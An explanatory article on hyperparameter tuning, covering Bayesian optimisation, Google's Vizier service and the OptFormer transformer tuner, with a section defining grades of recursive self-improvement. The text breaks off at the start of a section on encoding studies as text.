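# Learned optimisers trained on past optimisation runs, and their part in recursive self-improvement

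## Black-box optimisation, learned optimisers and recursive self-improvement: the basic ideas

A learned optimiser is an optimisation procedure learned from training on many problems rather than written by hand. Machine learning supplies plenty of such problems, because anyone who trains a neural network must first choose settings, and good ones are hard to guess. Software that searches for good settings can record all the settings it tries and the resulting scores. Google's tuning service Vizier has collected such records for years. Since 2022, researchers have trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind large language models, to continue these records, so that the network proposes the next settings to try.

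A tuner of this kind is a neural network used to improve other neural networks, and engineers could in principle use it on its own successor. That brings it close to recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could improve the systems that do the improving, round after round. How close depends mostly on which system gets better and whether that improvement helps the next round.

### A tuning problem

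Before training a small convolutional network to sort images from the CIFAR-10 benchmark into ten classes, somebody has to choose its hyperparameters, the settings that are fixed before training. One is the learning rate, which governs how far the network's weights move at each step. Another is the rule for updating the weights, which could be plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam, a variant that adapts the step for each weight. If one training run takes five hours, a hundred runs, one after another, take about three weeks.

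*Towards Learning Universal Hyperparameter Optimizers with Transformers*, by Chen, Song and colleagues, which introduced the transformer tuner OptFormer, includes a record of this search. The learning rate can range from 0.000001 to 0.01, on a logarithmic scale, and the update rule is SGD or Adam. The first run used SGD with a learning rate of about 0.0021 and reached an accuracy of 0.695. The second used Adam with a rate of about 0.00038 and reached 0.716.

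Most of the vocabulary comes from that record. The *objective* is the function that takes a pair of settings and returns the accuracy. The *search space* is the set of all permitted pairs. A *trial* is one tested pair and its measured accuracy. A *study* is the whole optimisation run, including its search space, goal and trials. A *trajectory* is the sequence of trials in the order they happened.

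Nobody can write this objective down as a formula. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) calls a function a black box when it has no known structure, such as linearity, that a search could exploit. In the problems it describes, an evaluation also returns a value but no derivatives. Black-box optimisation is the search for the best input under these two conditions. The lack of derivatives separates tuning from ordinary training, where derivatives give the direction in which to move each weight. The tuner gets only one number after five hours, with no indication of which direction to move in.

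### Grid search and random search

The simplest approach is grid search, which might combine each of ten learning rates with both update rules, train the resulting twenty networks and keep the best. Random search tries the same number of combinations but draws them at random, and it usually does at least as well. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, compared it with a large earlier study that had used grid and manual search on neural networks. Over the same search space, random search found models as good or better in a small fraction of the computation time.

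The reason is that most hyperparameters hardly matter, and nobody knows beforehand which ones do. Suppose a search covers two numerical settings with 100 trials, and only one of the two affects the score. A ten-by-ten grid tests only ten distinct values of that setting, each ten times, while 100 random trials test 100 distinct values.

Grid search and random search don't use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. If the first thirty runs show that every learning rate above 0.005 ruins the classifier, both methods keep testing learning rates above 0.005.

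### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses the results. The idea goes back to work by Kushner and Močkus in the 1960s and 1970s, and machine-learning researchers took it up in earnest after 2012. In Frazier's outline the procedure runs like this:

1. Test a handful of settings, often random ones.
2. Fit a *surrogate model* to the trials so far. This is a cheap statistical model of the objective that predicts the score of any untested setting and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction.
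3. Use an *acquisition function*, a rule that scores untested settings by how useful a trial there would be, and find the setting that maximises it.
4. Run the real, expensive test at that setting, add the result to the data and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Step 3 is also a search, but it is fast because evaluating the surrogate takes a fraction of a second, whereas evaluating the real objective takes hours.

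The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, though *Information-theoretic Bayesian Optimization* (2025) lists random forests and Bayesian neural networks as popular alternatives. A Gaussian process gives the score at each untested setting a normal distribution, with a predicted mean and standard deviation. It starts with a mean function, often a constant guess, and a kernel, which is a formula for how strongly the scores at two settings correlate. The correlation falls as the settings move apart.

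With a single trial behind it the arithmetic is short. Call the prior guess m, the prior standard deviation s, the observed score y, and the correlation between the tested and the untested setting ρ. Then

predicted mean = m + ρ(y − m)

predicted standard deviation = s√(1 − ρ²)

A trial reduces uncertainty mainly about settings close to the one tested. Suppose the prior guess for the classifier's score is 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the first trial scores 0.70. A nearby learning rate, whose score has a correlation of 0.9 with the tested one, now has a predicted score of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.044. A distant one, with a correlation of 0.1, has a predicted score of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.0995.

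With more trials the same formulas become matrix equations, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of trials. According to Frazier, the method works well with fewer than 20 dimensions and, typically, a few hundred evaluations. It also has a cold-start problem. Pineda Arango, Wistuba and colleagues (2021) point out in *HPO-B* that every search begins with little or no knowledge of its objective, however many similar searches came before it. This is much of the reason for learning from old studies.

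### Choosing the next trial: expected improvement and upper confidence bound

Suppose the best score so far is 0.80 and there are two candidates to test next. The surrogate predicts a score of 0.79 for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 0.75 for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A search that always tested the candidate with the highest prediction would choose A.

Expected improvement (EI), the most common acquisition function, is the average amount by which the new trial will beat the best score so far, where a trial that falls short counts as zero. Because the prediction is a normal distribution, the average has an exact formula:

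EI = Δ·Φ(Δ/σ) + σ·φ(Δ/σ)

Here Δ is the predicted mean minus the best score so far, σ is the standard deviation, Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value, and φ is the height of the bell curve at that value.

For A, Δ is −0.01 and Δ/σ is −1. Φ is then 0.159 and φ is 0.242, so EI = −0.0016 + 0.0024, or about 0.0008. For B, Δ is −0.05 and Δ/σ is −0.5, so Φ is 0.309, φ is 0.352, and EI = −0.0154 + 0.0352, or about 0.0198. B's EI is about 24 times A's, despite B's lower mean. A result two standard deviations better than predicted would be 0.81 for A and 0.95 for B. A bad result only uses up one trial, since the search keeps the 0.80 it already has.

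EI measures only the improvement expected from the next trial. Frazier derives it from a thought experiment in which exactly one trial remains, and it is optimal in that case. With fifty trials left, a test with no expected improvement could still be worth its five hours for what it reveals about the rest of the space, but EI doesn't account for that information. Computing the best choice over many steps is possible in principle but extremely hard in practice.

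Upper confidence bound, a simpler rule, adds a multiple κ of the standard deviation to the predicted mean and picks the candidate with the highest total. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012) traces the approach to work by Srinivas and colleagues in 2010. With κ = 2, candidate A gets 0.79 + 0.02 = 0.81 and candidate B gets 0.75 + 0.20 = 0.95, so the search again tests B. It would test A if κ were below about 0.44, for example at κ = 0.2.

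So somebody has to choose κ, the kernel and the kernel's parameters. Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*, write that most tuning methods need extensive tuning themselves and that each does well only on a narrow class of problems. They propose training a network on a large collection of past searches so that it learns how to search.

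### Outer loop and inner loop

The classifier example uses two optimisers, and a learned optimiser could replace either. SGD or Adam is the *inner-loop optimiser*, which uses a gradient to update the weights at every step, thousands of times per training run. The tuner is the *outer-loop optimiser*, which makes one decision per run and gets one score back. OptFormer is a learned outer-loop optimiser, and VeLO, a network that replaces Adam, is a learned inner-loop optimiser. The distinction matters for any claim about self-improvement because every neural network, including a learned optimiser, needs an inner-loop optimiser to train it, but doesn't need an outer-loop one if somebody picks the settings by hand.

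The alignment literature also uses "learned optimisation" in another sense. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), it means that a trained model internally runs an optimisation algorithm, whose objective may differ from the one its developers trained the model on.

Learned outer-loop optimisers existed before transformers. Klein and colleagues mention recurrent networks that proposed candidate solutions one after another, but these were small, handled only short searches and did not generalise beyond the kind of problem they were trained on. Methods that transferred knowledge from earlier studies usually needed every study to have the same search space, so records of tuning a learning rate and an update rule could not help tune a decision tree. Converting the records to text avoids this restriction.

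### Why a trajectory can pass for a sentence

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numbers or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a list of numbers, combines information across positions through a mechanism called attention, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the network's weights on recorded sequences so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. It does this by minimising the sum of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. A correct token with p = 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with p = 0.01 adds 4.6. To generate a sequence, the software draws a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it and runs the network again.

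The sequence does not have to be prose. Chen and colleagues encode it as a text description of the search space, followed by the trials as whole numbers. Each numerical range is divided into 1,000 steps. On the logarithmic scale, a learning rate of 0.0021 lies 83% of the way from the lowest to the highest permitted value, so its token is 831. SGD is option 0 and Adam is option 1. Scores run from 0 for the worst in the record to 999 for the best. Without separators, the two trials of the classifier study are written as 831, 0, 0, 645, 1, 999.

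The next number in that string is a learning rate. In a recorded study, an optimiser chose it after all the earlier trials had finished, so a network that predicts it well has in effect learned to choose as that optimiser did. Training a model to reproduce the choices in its data is called *behavioural cloning*. To tune something new, the software feeds the network the search space and the trials so far, samples the tokens of the next setting, runs the training with that setting and adds the measured score to the end of the string.

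The two accuracies, 0.695 and 0.716, are close together, but they get the lowest and highest possible score tokens because they are the only two in the record. If a network were trained only on complete records of 100 trials, the start of a new study would be unlike its training data. Klein and colleagues dealt with this by also cutting records to 5, 10, 20 or 50 trials before scaling the scores.

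### Two benchmarks: BBOB and HPO-B

Comparing optimisers on real training runs would cost too much, so researchers mostly use two substitutes. Both also provide training data for learned optimisers.

BBOB, short for Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking, is a set of 24 mathematical functions, part of a software platform that Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, describe. The functions are public, but the optimiser may only query them. *Revisiting Bayesian Optimization in the light of the COCO benchmark* (2021) lists the five groups:

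- separable functions, which are sums of one-variable functions;
- functions with low or moderate conditioning, meaning that they are not far more sensitive in one direction than in another;
- functions with a single optimum and high conditioning;
- functions with many local optima and a helpful overall shape;
- functions with many local optima and little overall shape.

Each function comes in many *instances*, which differ by a random shift of the optimum and a random rotation of the coordinates. An optimiser therefore cannot score well by memorising where the optimum lies, and anyone training a learned optimiser can generate as many new problems as they like. The performance measure is the number of function evaluations needed to reach a target value. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question which regularities are common in real optimisation problems. A good result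 on BBOB therefore does not guarantee a good result on the classifier.

HPO-B is a collection of real tuning results that Pineda Arango and colleagues assembled from OpenML, a public repository of machine-learning experiments. The full collection holds about 6.4 million evaluations across 176 search spaces and 196 datasets, but 9% of the search spaces account for 99.3% of the evaluations. The team therefore also released a version with the 16 best-covered search spaces and 101 datasets, and another that splits each space's datasets 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets. The 16 spaces cover support vector machines, decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and regularised linear models, but no neural networks.

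The score on HPO-B is normalised regret, which is the difference in accuracy between the best known setting and the best one found so far, divided by the difference between the best and worst known settings. If accuracies on a task range from 0.50 to 0.90 and the best setting found so far scores 0.88, the normalised regret is (0.90 − 0.88)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.05.

A trial on HPO-B looks up a recorded result in a table, so it works only for settings that somebody has already tested. The benchmark therefore also has a continuous variant, in which a boosted-tree model fitted to the recorded results predicts the scores of settings in between. Klein and colleagues, who use a similar method, warn that such predictions can be inaccurate far from the recorded points.

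A method's rank on one kind of benchmark is a poor guide to its rank on the other. Klein and colleagues found that CQR, a variant of Bayesian optimisation, was competitive on the tuning benchmarks but poor on the continuous synthetic functions. Public data is also still narrow, as their training set shows. It contains 557,100 trajectories, from six optimisers that each ran 30 times on each of 3,095 tasks, but 91.4% of those tasks come from two collections, HPO-B and TabRepo.

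### Recursive self-improvement and its three grades

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for quite different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found some definitions so wide that nearly any technology since the dawn of humanity would qualify, and others that require full automation. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recalls an older sense from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in which the improvement must increase the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task. This sense is the useful one for optimisers, so recursive self-improvement here means a process in which an AI system's output improves that system or its successor, and the improved version is better at producing the next improvement.

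A *one-off contribution* is not recursive self-improvement. If a learned tuner finds a setting that raises the image classifier's score from 0.72 to 0.75, one AI system has improved another, but the classifier only sorts pictures and the tuner is no better than before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that growing AI participation in AI development does not demonstrate a sustained process of improvement, and that a change to one component need not raise a system's general ability to do research.

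In a *closed loop*, a system's output improves that system or its successor. The tuner is a neural network with a learning rate of its own, so the loop is closed if it picks the learning rate for training the next tuner and the next tuner searches better as a result. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the idea more broadly, to the whole system of AI research and development, including the processes that evaluate, train and deploy successor models. It notes that closure can be high while people still do a substantial part of the work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that weak, non-autonomous loops are arguably running already. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a loop is closed only if no human reviews the changes. The definition used here allows human review.

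The gains from a closed loop can still shrink towards zero. Suppose each tuner is better than the last by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, with the gain halving every round. The loop stays closed, but the total improvement levels off at about 21%. In a *self-sustaining loop*, each round's percentage gain over the previous tuner is at least as large as the gain of the round before. At a steady 10%, the tuner is 2.6 times as good after ten rounds. The gain also has to come from the loop itself. If it holds at 10% only because the laboratory doubles its computing power every round, the loop is not self-sustaining.

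Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter term, "self-sustaining acceleration", which requires the growth rate to rise as the technology improves while outside inputs such as human labour stay fixed. In their basic model this happens when a 1% better technology speeds up further improvement by more than 1%. At exactly 1%, growth is exponential at a constant rate, so the loop is self-sustaining but does not accelerate. Below 1%, growth fizzles out. The intelligence explosion that the mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 is more extreme still, because they define it as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Even showing that a loop is self-sustaining, rather than merely closed, requires measuring the gains of at least two successive rounds.

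## Google Vizier: how a black-box optimisation service works

Vizier is Google's central service for solving tuning problems like the image classifier's. *Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017) describes its design and explains that the service is named after the high official who advised rulers. The service only proposes settings, and the user's own machines test them.

Packages such as HyperOpt and Spearmint could already run Bayesian optimisation, but each user had to install and run them locally. Google put the optimiser on its own servers, where the Vizier team could upgrade the algorithms without any work from users. As a side effect, every user's trials accumulated in one database. The way the service handles a request determines what that database holds and what a transformer could later learn from it.

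### One request from start to finish

The engineer who wants to tune the image classifier first writes a study configuration. It gives the study's name and owner, who else may see it, whether to maximise or minimise the score, and the permitted values of each setting. A setting can be a continuous range, a range of whole numbers, an ordered set of numbers or an unordered set of labels. The learning rate is a continuous range with logarithmic scaling, and the update rule is a set of two labels, SGD and Adam. The rest is a loop of a few lines in the engineer's program:

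1. **Create the study.** The program sends the configuration, and the service stores it and returns an identifier. If a study with the same name exists, the service returns that study's identifier, so fifty machines can run the same program and all join one study.
2. **Request a suggestion.** The program sends a *worker handle*, which is a name for the machine. Computing a suggestion can take a while, so the service immediately returns a reference number for the computation. The program checks back until the suggestion is ready, for example Adam with a learning rate of 0.00038.
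3. **Evaluate it.** The machine trains the network with those settings for five hours. During training it can send intermediate accuracies and check whether to stop early.
4. **Report the result.** The program sends the final accuracy, the service marks the trial as completed, and the loop goes back to step 2 until the study is finished.

The service receives only a list of settings and a number, not the images, the network or the training code. The number can come from any source. Golovin and colleagues used Vizier to improve a recipe for chocolate chip cookies, with settings that included butter, salt, cayenne and baking time. Contractors baked the suggested recipes about twice a week, visitors to Google's cafes rated the cookies in a survey, and the team entered the ratings as scores.

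### Locks, lost work and stateless algorithms

Google runs the suggestion service on many machines in several data centres. When one of them receives a request, it first locks the study so that no other machine works on it. The lock lasts for a fixed time, and a separate thread on the machine keeps renewing it. If the machine crashes or another job displaces the work, the renewals stop and the lock expires. A process named DanglingWorkFinder then finds the abandoned study and assigns it to a different machine.

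If a study itself causes the crash, for example because its trials trigger a bug in a new version of the algorithm, reassigning it would crash each new machine in turn. DanglingWorkFinder therefore suspends any study it has picked up too many times and alerts the Vizier team.

If the engineer's machine fails three hours into a training run, it can restart under the same worker handle and get the same suggestion. If the program saved the weights along the way, training can resume from the last save. Several machines can also share one handle so that they all receive the same trial, which is useful for a network too large to train on one machine.

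The algorithms are *stateless*, meaning they keep nothing in memory between requests. For each suggestion, the software reads the study's trials from the database, fits the surrogate to them, proposes a setting and discards the surrogate. This repeats work, but it lets any machine take over any study at any moment, because everything the algorithm needs is in the database. The service can also switch to a different algorithm mid-study. Users can correct past trials too. When the bakers ran low on an ingredient and used less than suggested, the team could change the trial to match what they had baked, and the next suggestion took the change into account.

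Statelessness became a problem as engineers began to use Vizier for very large numbers of trials on functions that take little compute to evaluate. Evolutionary algorithms suit such problems because they keep a population of good settings and mutate them, and each update takes the same time however long the study is. But a stateless version has to read every past trial and rebuild the population for each suggestion. *Open Source Vizier* (Song, Perel and colleagues, 2022) describes a solution in which the algorithm saves its population in the database as a note attached to the study. At the next request, it reads the note and only the newest trials.

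### The default algorithm in 2017

In 2017, Vizier's default algorithm for studies with fewer than 1,000 trials was *batched Gaussian process bandits*. This is Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process as the surrogate and expected improvement as the acquisition function, adapted to suggest several trials without waiting for the results of earlier ones.

The kernel was of a common type named Matérn. In the version that Google uses now, the correlation between two scores is

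K = (1 + δ + δ²/3)·e^(−δ)

For a single setting, δ is √5 times the distance divided by a *length scale*. With each range rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and a length scale of 0.5, two values 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.97. The correlation falls to 0.52 for values 0.5 apart and to 0.14 for values at opposite ends of the range.

Each setting has its own length scale, which the software estimates from the trials, so the surrogate can reflect how much each setting matters. If SGD's momentum hardly affects the score, momentum gets a long length scale, and two trials that differ only in momentum count as nearly the same test.

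The limit of 1,000 trials exists because the time needed to fit an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of trials. If a fit to 100 trials took a hundredth of a second, a fit to 1,000 would take ten seconds and a fit to 10,000 almost three hours, and the stateless design requires a new fit for each suggestion. For studies with tens of thousands of trials or more, Golovin and colleagues recommended a proprietary local search, which they do not describe. They had also considered neural networks as surrogates, which scale better, but found them too sensitive to their own hyperparameters.

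The benchmark used eight standard test functions in 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 dimensions, and ran each optimiser 100 times on each. The score was the *optimality gap*, the difference between the best value found and the true optimum, divided by random search's gap after the same number of trials. The benchmark also included random search with twice as many trials, which some researchers had claimed was about as good as Bayesian optimisation. In these tests, that was true only above roughly 16 dimensions.

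### What changed by 2024

*The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Vizier's current default algorithm. It still uses a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel, but most of the other parts are different.

| Part | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition function | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound with κ = 1.8 |
| Search for the best candidate | Proprietary hill climbing from random starting points | Firefly algorithm, up to 75,000 candidates |
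| Limit on where to test | None described | Trust region around earlier trials |
| Settings without an order | One coordinate per label | Match or mismatch |
| Raw scores | Rescaling, usually with a nonlinear mapping | Five-step transformation |
| Several suggestions at once | Batched bandits | Upper confidence bound, then pure exploration |

A κ of 1.8 is high compared with other open-source tools, so upper confidence bound strongly favours points where the surrogate is uncertain. The surrogate is least certain where it has no data nearby, which at the start of a study means the corners of the search space. Many of the early trials would therefore test extreme learning rates that are rarely any good.

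The *trust region* prevents this by requiring each new numerical setting to lie close to one already tested. On the rescaled ranges, the permitted distance after t trials with D settings is

0.2 + 0.3·t/(5(D + 1))

The first trial is always at the centre of the search space, which for the classifier is a learning rate of 0.0001. The second trial's learning rate must lie between roughly 0.000013 and 0.00076. The restriction disappears once the distance passes 0.5, which takes more than 15 trials with two settings and more than 105 with twenty.

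Vizier transforms the scores to limit the effect of bad runs. If one training run diverges and returns a loss of a million, the differences between all the other runs become negligible on the surrogate's scale. Vizier first compresses the scores worse than the median so that they are distributed like the lower half of a bell curve. It then stretches the better end slightly. On a scale from −0.5 for the worst score to 0.5 for the best, a score halfway between them moves from 0 to −0.05, which leaves 55% of the scale for the better half. A run that produced no score gets −1.0, which is low enough to keep the search away without distorting the other scores.

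When ten machines request suggestions at once, choosing by upper confidence bound alone would give them all the same setting. The software avoids this by including unfinished trials when it calculates uncertainty, which it can do because a Gaussian process's standard deviation depends only on the trials' settings, not their scores. The first request after a new result normally gets the setting with the highest upper confidence bound. The other nine get settings chosen by *pure exploration*, which picks the most uncertain setting within the region where a good score is still plausible.

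Song and colleagues compared this algorithm with six other packages at their default settings, with 100 trials per run and 20 runs per function. On the 20-dimensional BBOB functions Vizier was competitive, though HEBO often matched it late in the run. Vizier's lead was clearer with more dimensions, with parameters that have no natural order, and with large batches. The choice of 20 dimensions favoured Vizier. The team chose that number because smaller problems did not show the benefits of Vizier's components, and they acknowledge that most real studies have smaller search spaces.

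One extra test switched Ax, a package that normally uses expected improvement, to Vizier's upper confidence bound rule, and Ax's median result stayed about the same. So the acquisition function probably accounts for little of Vizier's advantage over Ax, and the rest of the system for more. One other part is the Firefly algorithm, which searches for the best candidate by moving a pool of candidates towards those with higher acquisition values and away from those with lower ones. It found better maxima than the standard gradient-based method at every time budget tested.

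### Stopping bad trials early

A five-hour training run often looks unpromising after half an hour. Vizier has two rules for stopping such trials early, both based on the intermediate scores that the user's program sends during training.

The *median stopping rule* averages each finished trial's scores up to the current step, and stops the running trial if its best score so far is below the median of those averages. Suppose three trials have finished, with averages of 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70 up to step 5. The median is 0.66, so the rule stops a running trial whose best score by step 5 is 0.64. If a full run has 50 steps and takes five hours, the stopped trial has used half an hour.

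The rule is lenient because it compares a running trial's best score with the average scores of finished trials. The finished trial with an average of 0.66 might have scored 0.58, 0.64, 0.67, 0.70 and 0.71 in its first five steps. A running trial with a best score of 0.67 would pass the comparison, even though the finished trial had reached 0.71 by the same point. But the rule can still stop a trial that starts badly and would have ended up the best, such as a network with a low learning rate.

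Golovin and colleagues tried the rule on several tuning problems, including an image classifier for CIFAR-10 with 16 hyperparameters and a language model with 12. It was two to three times faster than random search and always found the best trial. They also replayed a large set of finished random-search trials in shuffled orders, and the rule almost never stopped the one that would have finished best. The comparison was with random search, so it doesn't show how much time the rule saves when a Gaussian process chooses the trials and fewer of them are bad.

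The *performance curve rule* predicts a running trial's final score by extrapolating its learning curve. It does this with a Gaussian process fitted to the curves of finished trials, using a kernel that measures how similar two curves are. If the best score so far is 0.76 and the predicted final score is 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the trial has about a 0.1% chance of setting a new best, so the rule stops it. In tests on deep neural networks, runs with the rule used about 50% fewer CPU-hours than runs without it and reached comparable optimality gaps. Earlier researchers had reported savings of 40% to 60% with a less flexible model of the curves.

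### Transfer learning: a stack of regressors

Teams often tune the same system repeatedly, for example each time they have new data, and a new study could use the results of earlier ones instead of starting from scratch. Fitting one Gaussian process to all the trials together is impractical for long histories, because the computation time grows with the cube of the number of trials.

Vizier instead builds a stack of Gaussian processes, one per study. It fits the bottom process to the oldest study in the usual way. It fits the next to the *residuals* of the second study, which are the differences between the measured scores and the bottom process's predictions. Each later study adds another level. With 30 studies of six trials each, fitting 30 small processes takes about 1/900 of the computation needed to fit one process to all 180 trials.

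Suppose the old stack predicts a score of 0.70 for a setting and the new study measures 0.74, so the residual is +0.04. For a nearby setting, the old stack might predict 0.72 and the new level might predict a residual of +0.03, which makes the combined prediction 0.75. If the new scores all differ from the old ones by the same constant, the best setting stays the same and the new level only has to learn the shift.

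To combine the uncertainties, Vizier takes a weighted geometric mean of the two standard deviations:

σ = σ_new^β · σ_old^(1−β)

The weight β is roughly the current study's share of the trials in the two most recent studies. With six trials in each, β is about 0.5, so standard deviations of 0.10 for the new level and 0.02 for the stack below combine to 0.045. After 60 trials in the current study, β is about 0.91 and the combined standard deviation is 0.086. Old studies lose influence as the current study adds trials, so a badly chosen one slows the search but doesn't permanently misdirect it.

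Golovin and colleagues tested the stack on the eight benchmark functions in 10 dimensions. They ran 30 studies in sequence, each with only six trials and access to all earlier studies. Six trials are far too few to learn the shape of a 10-dimensional function, and the surrogate also had eight hyperparameters to estimate. But the gap shrank steadily from study to study, ending at 37% of random search's gap.

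The baseline in this experiment was weak because random search carried nothing over between studies. By the end, the experiment compared an optimiser that had data from 174 earlier trials with one that made six fresh guesses. The result shows that the stack passes on useful information, but the experiment didn't compare the stack with a simpler way of reusing those trials, such as starting from the best setting found so far.

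The curve also resembles self-improvement, since the trials from each study improve the next search. But the trials add knowledge of only one objective, and there is nothing left to gain once the search has found the best setting. Like most transfer methods before OptFormer, the stack works only between studies with shared settings. The 2024 report by Song and colleagues omits transfer learning, although it notes that Google's internal version still supports it.

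### Three versions, their rivals and their use

Three services share the name Vizier. Google Vizier is internal, Vertex AI Vizier is the commercial version for Google Cloud customers, and Open Source Vizier is a Python package that anyone can run on their own server. The open-source version appeared in 2022 without the default algorithm, which Google withheld for proprietary and legal reasons. The 2024 report came with a Python reimplementation of the algorithm.

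Both public versions were still available in 2026. Google Cloud documents the commercial service in its *Vertex AI V1 API* reference, last updated in April 2026, and its *Vertex AI Vizier overview* presents the service as a tool for any adjustable system that is expensive to test. Development of the open-source package has been slow. Google (2025) released version 0.1.24 in February 2025 with the status "alpha", and a development build from February 2026 on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, has the same version number. Users of Optuna, a popular rival package, can also call Vizier's algorithm through a wrapper that the developer gen740 last updated in June 2025. Amazon and Microsoft sell comparable tuning services in SageMaker and Azure.

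If a test takes only milliseconds, communication with the Open Source Vizier server may take longer than the test. Song and colleagues (2022) also advise against using it for problems with more than about 100,000 parameters or a million evaluations. That excludes inner-loop tasks such as setting the weights of a large network directly, so Vizier serves as an outer-loop optimiser.

Google's published usage figures count different things:

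- In 2017, Golovin and colleagues gave no total, but mentioned one research project on recurrent networks whose studies together contained millions of trials.
- In July 2022, Song and colleagues reported millions of optimisation tasks and thousands of monthly users.
- In August 2022, Chen and Song (2022), in *OptFormer*, wrote that people had used Vizier more than 10 million times in five years.
- In August 2024, the report on the default algorithm put the number of objectives tuned at more than 70 million.

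None of these sources defines a "use" or an "objective", and a single study can have several objectives, so the last two figures don't show that usage grew sevenfold in two years.

Google has also used Vizier in AI development. *Open Source Vizier* (Song and Lee, 2023) lists computer architectures and language models among its uses, along with Search, Ads and YouTube. Google's researchers used it to tune the network that designed other networks in early neural architecture search, and to improve benchmark results on the company's own AI chips. These are one-off contributions in the sense set out earlier, because a better chip design or language model does not change how Vizier searches.

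Vizier has a feedback loop of sorts, but it depends on engineers to make the improvements. The team that maintains the service studies its database of past runs, looks for better algorithms, and installs them for everyone. The size of the gain is unknown because the 2024 report compares the current default algorithm with rival packages, not with the 2017 default.

Most researchers were not using anything like Vizier. Song and colleagues cite a survey that found only 7% of papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020, used a tuning method other than grid or random search.

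### What a stored study contains and what it leaves out

A stored study in Open Source Vizier has a name, a description, a configuration and a list of trials. The configuration holds the search space, each metric's name and whether to maximise or minimise it, the stopping rule, a hint about how noisy the measurements are, and a field for the algorithm. Each trial has settings, a status and scores. Users and algorithms can attach notes to the configuration or to individual trials.

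The search space can be nested. *OmniPred* (2024), which trained a language model to predict scores from such records, gives the example of a parameter named "beta" that exists only if the update rule is Adam. Names like "learning rate" are useful to a model that reads text, because they mean roughly the same thing in studies by different people. The study's name and description can identify the objective if the user made them informative. Otherwise, the record may not show whether a study tuned a speech recogniser or a robot, since both could have the same settings and metric.

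It also often fails to show which optimiser chose a given trial. Google wanted most users never to have to think about algorithms, so by default the service picks one and can switch to another in the middle of a study. The default has also changed. It used expected improvement in 2017, while *Multi-step Planning for Automated Hyperparameter Optimization with OptFormer* (2022) describes it as an upper confidence bound method. Some trials don't come from a Vizier algorithm, because users can insert their own, connect a custom optimiser, or edit a suggestion as the cookie bakers did.

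Suppose that after the same ten trials, one optimiser would test a learning rate close to the best so far, and another would pick one at random. A network trained by behavioural cloning on unlabelled records from both learns a blend, and will sometimes make a sensible choice and sometimes a random one. If each record starts with the optimiser's name, the network can learn the two behaviours separately, and a user can ask for the better one by putting that optimiser's name at the start of a new study.

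Google has not released the Vizier data, so Klein and colleagues had to generate the records for their open dataset themselves. This took an estimated 50,595 CPU-hours, even though no trial required an actual training run. The first line of every record gives the optimiser's name. The records leave out the names of tasks and of the options for categorical settings, because the team feared that a model would memorise them.

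The collection that Chen and colleagues took from the Vizier database for OptFormer has about 750,000 studies with an average of 300 trials each, or roughly 225 million trials in total, from vision, speech, language and robotics. In *Open Source Vizier*, a set of slides for the Vizier team, Song lists the preserved data as one benefit of running a central service and says it led to OptFormer.

Even with labels, each trial would give only the score of the setting the optimiser chose, not the scores of the settings it passed over. If an optimiser tested a learning rate of 0.0004 and got a score of 0.72, the record does not show whether 0.0008 would have scored 0.75. A network that learns to reproduce the optimiser's choice will learn to pick 0.0004 even if 0.0008 would have scored higher.

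## OptFormer: a transformer trained on past tuning runs

Before OptFormer, Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to tune settings without any recorded searches. In *Learning to Learn without Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent*, they let the network search artificial functions and trained it to find good values. Each network could handle only a fixed number of settings, a limit OptFormer removes by using text.

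### The recurrent optimiser

The 2016 system was a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step, it took in the last setting and its score, updated its memory and output the next setting. To train it, the team ran it for up to 100 steps on a random function, added up the values it found (lower was better), and adjusted its weights by gradient descent to reduce the total. This required the function's derivatives, which a real tuning problem doesn't provide, so the team drew the training functions from a Gaussian process, whose samples have derivatives. After training, the network needed only the scores.

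The sum of the raw values was a poor training objective. In a one-dimensional example, a network trained on it explored too little and often missed the best region. Networks did better when training rewarded improvements over the best value found so far.

The networks were also much faster than the Bayesian optimisation package Spearmint, taking 0.1 seconds to make 100 suggestions on a six-dimensional test function where Spearmint took 2,768. But speed matters less in real tuning. In one test on an image classifier, a single trial took at least 16 GPU-hours, so saving 28 seconds per suggestion made almost no difference. On the standard test functions, Spearmint did slightly better in low dimensions, and the networks did better as the number of dimensions rose to six.

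Chen and colleagues had to train a separate recurrent network for each number of settings, and training for long searches was difficult. They suggested feeding in the settings one at a time so that a single network could handle any number of them. OptFormer does this by representing the settings as a sequence of tokens. It also learns from stored records of past tuning runs, which the recurrent network could not do because its training needed derivatives at every point it chose to test.

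### Turning a study into text

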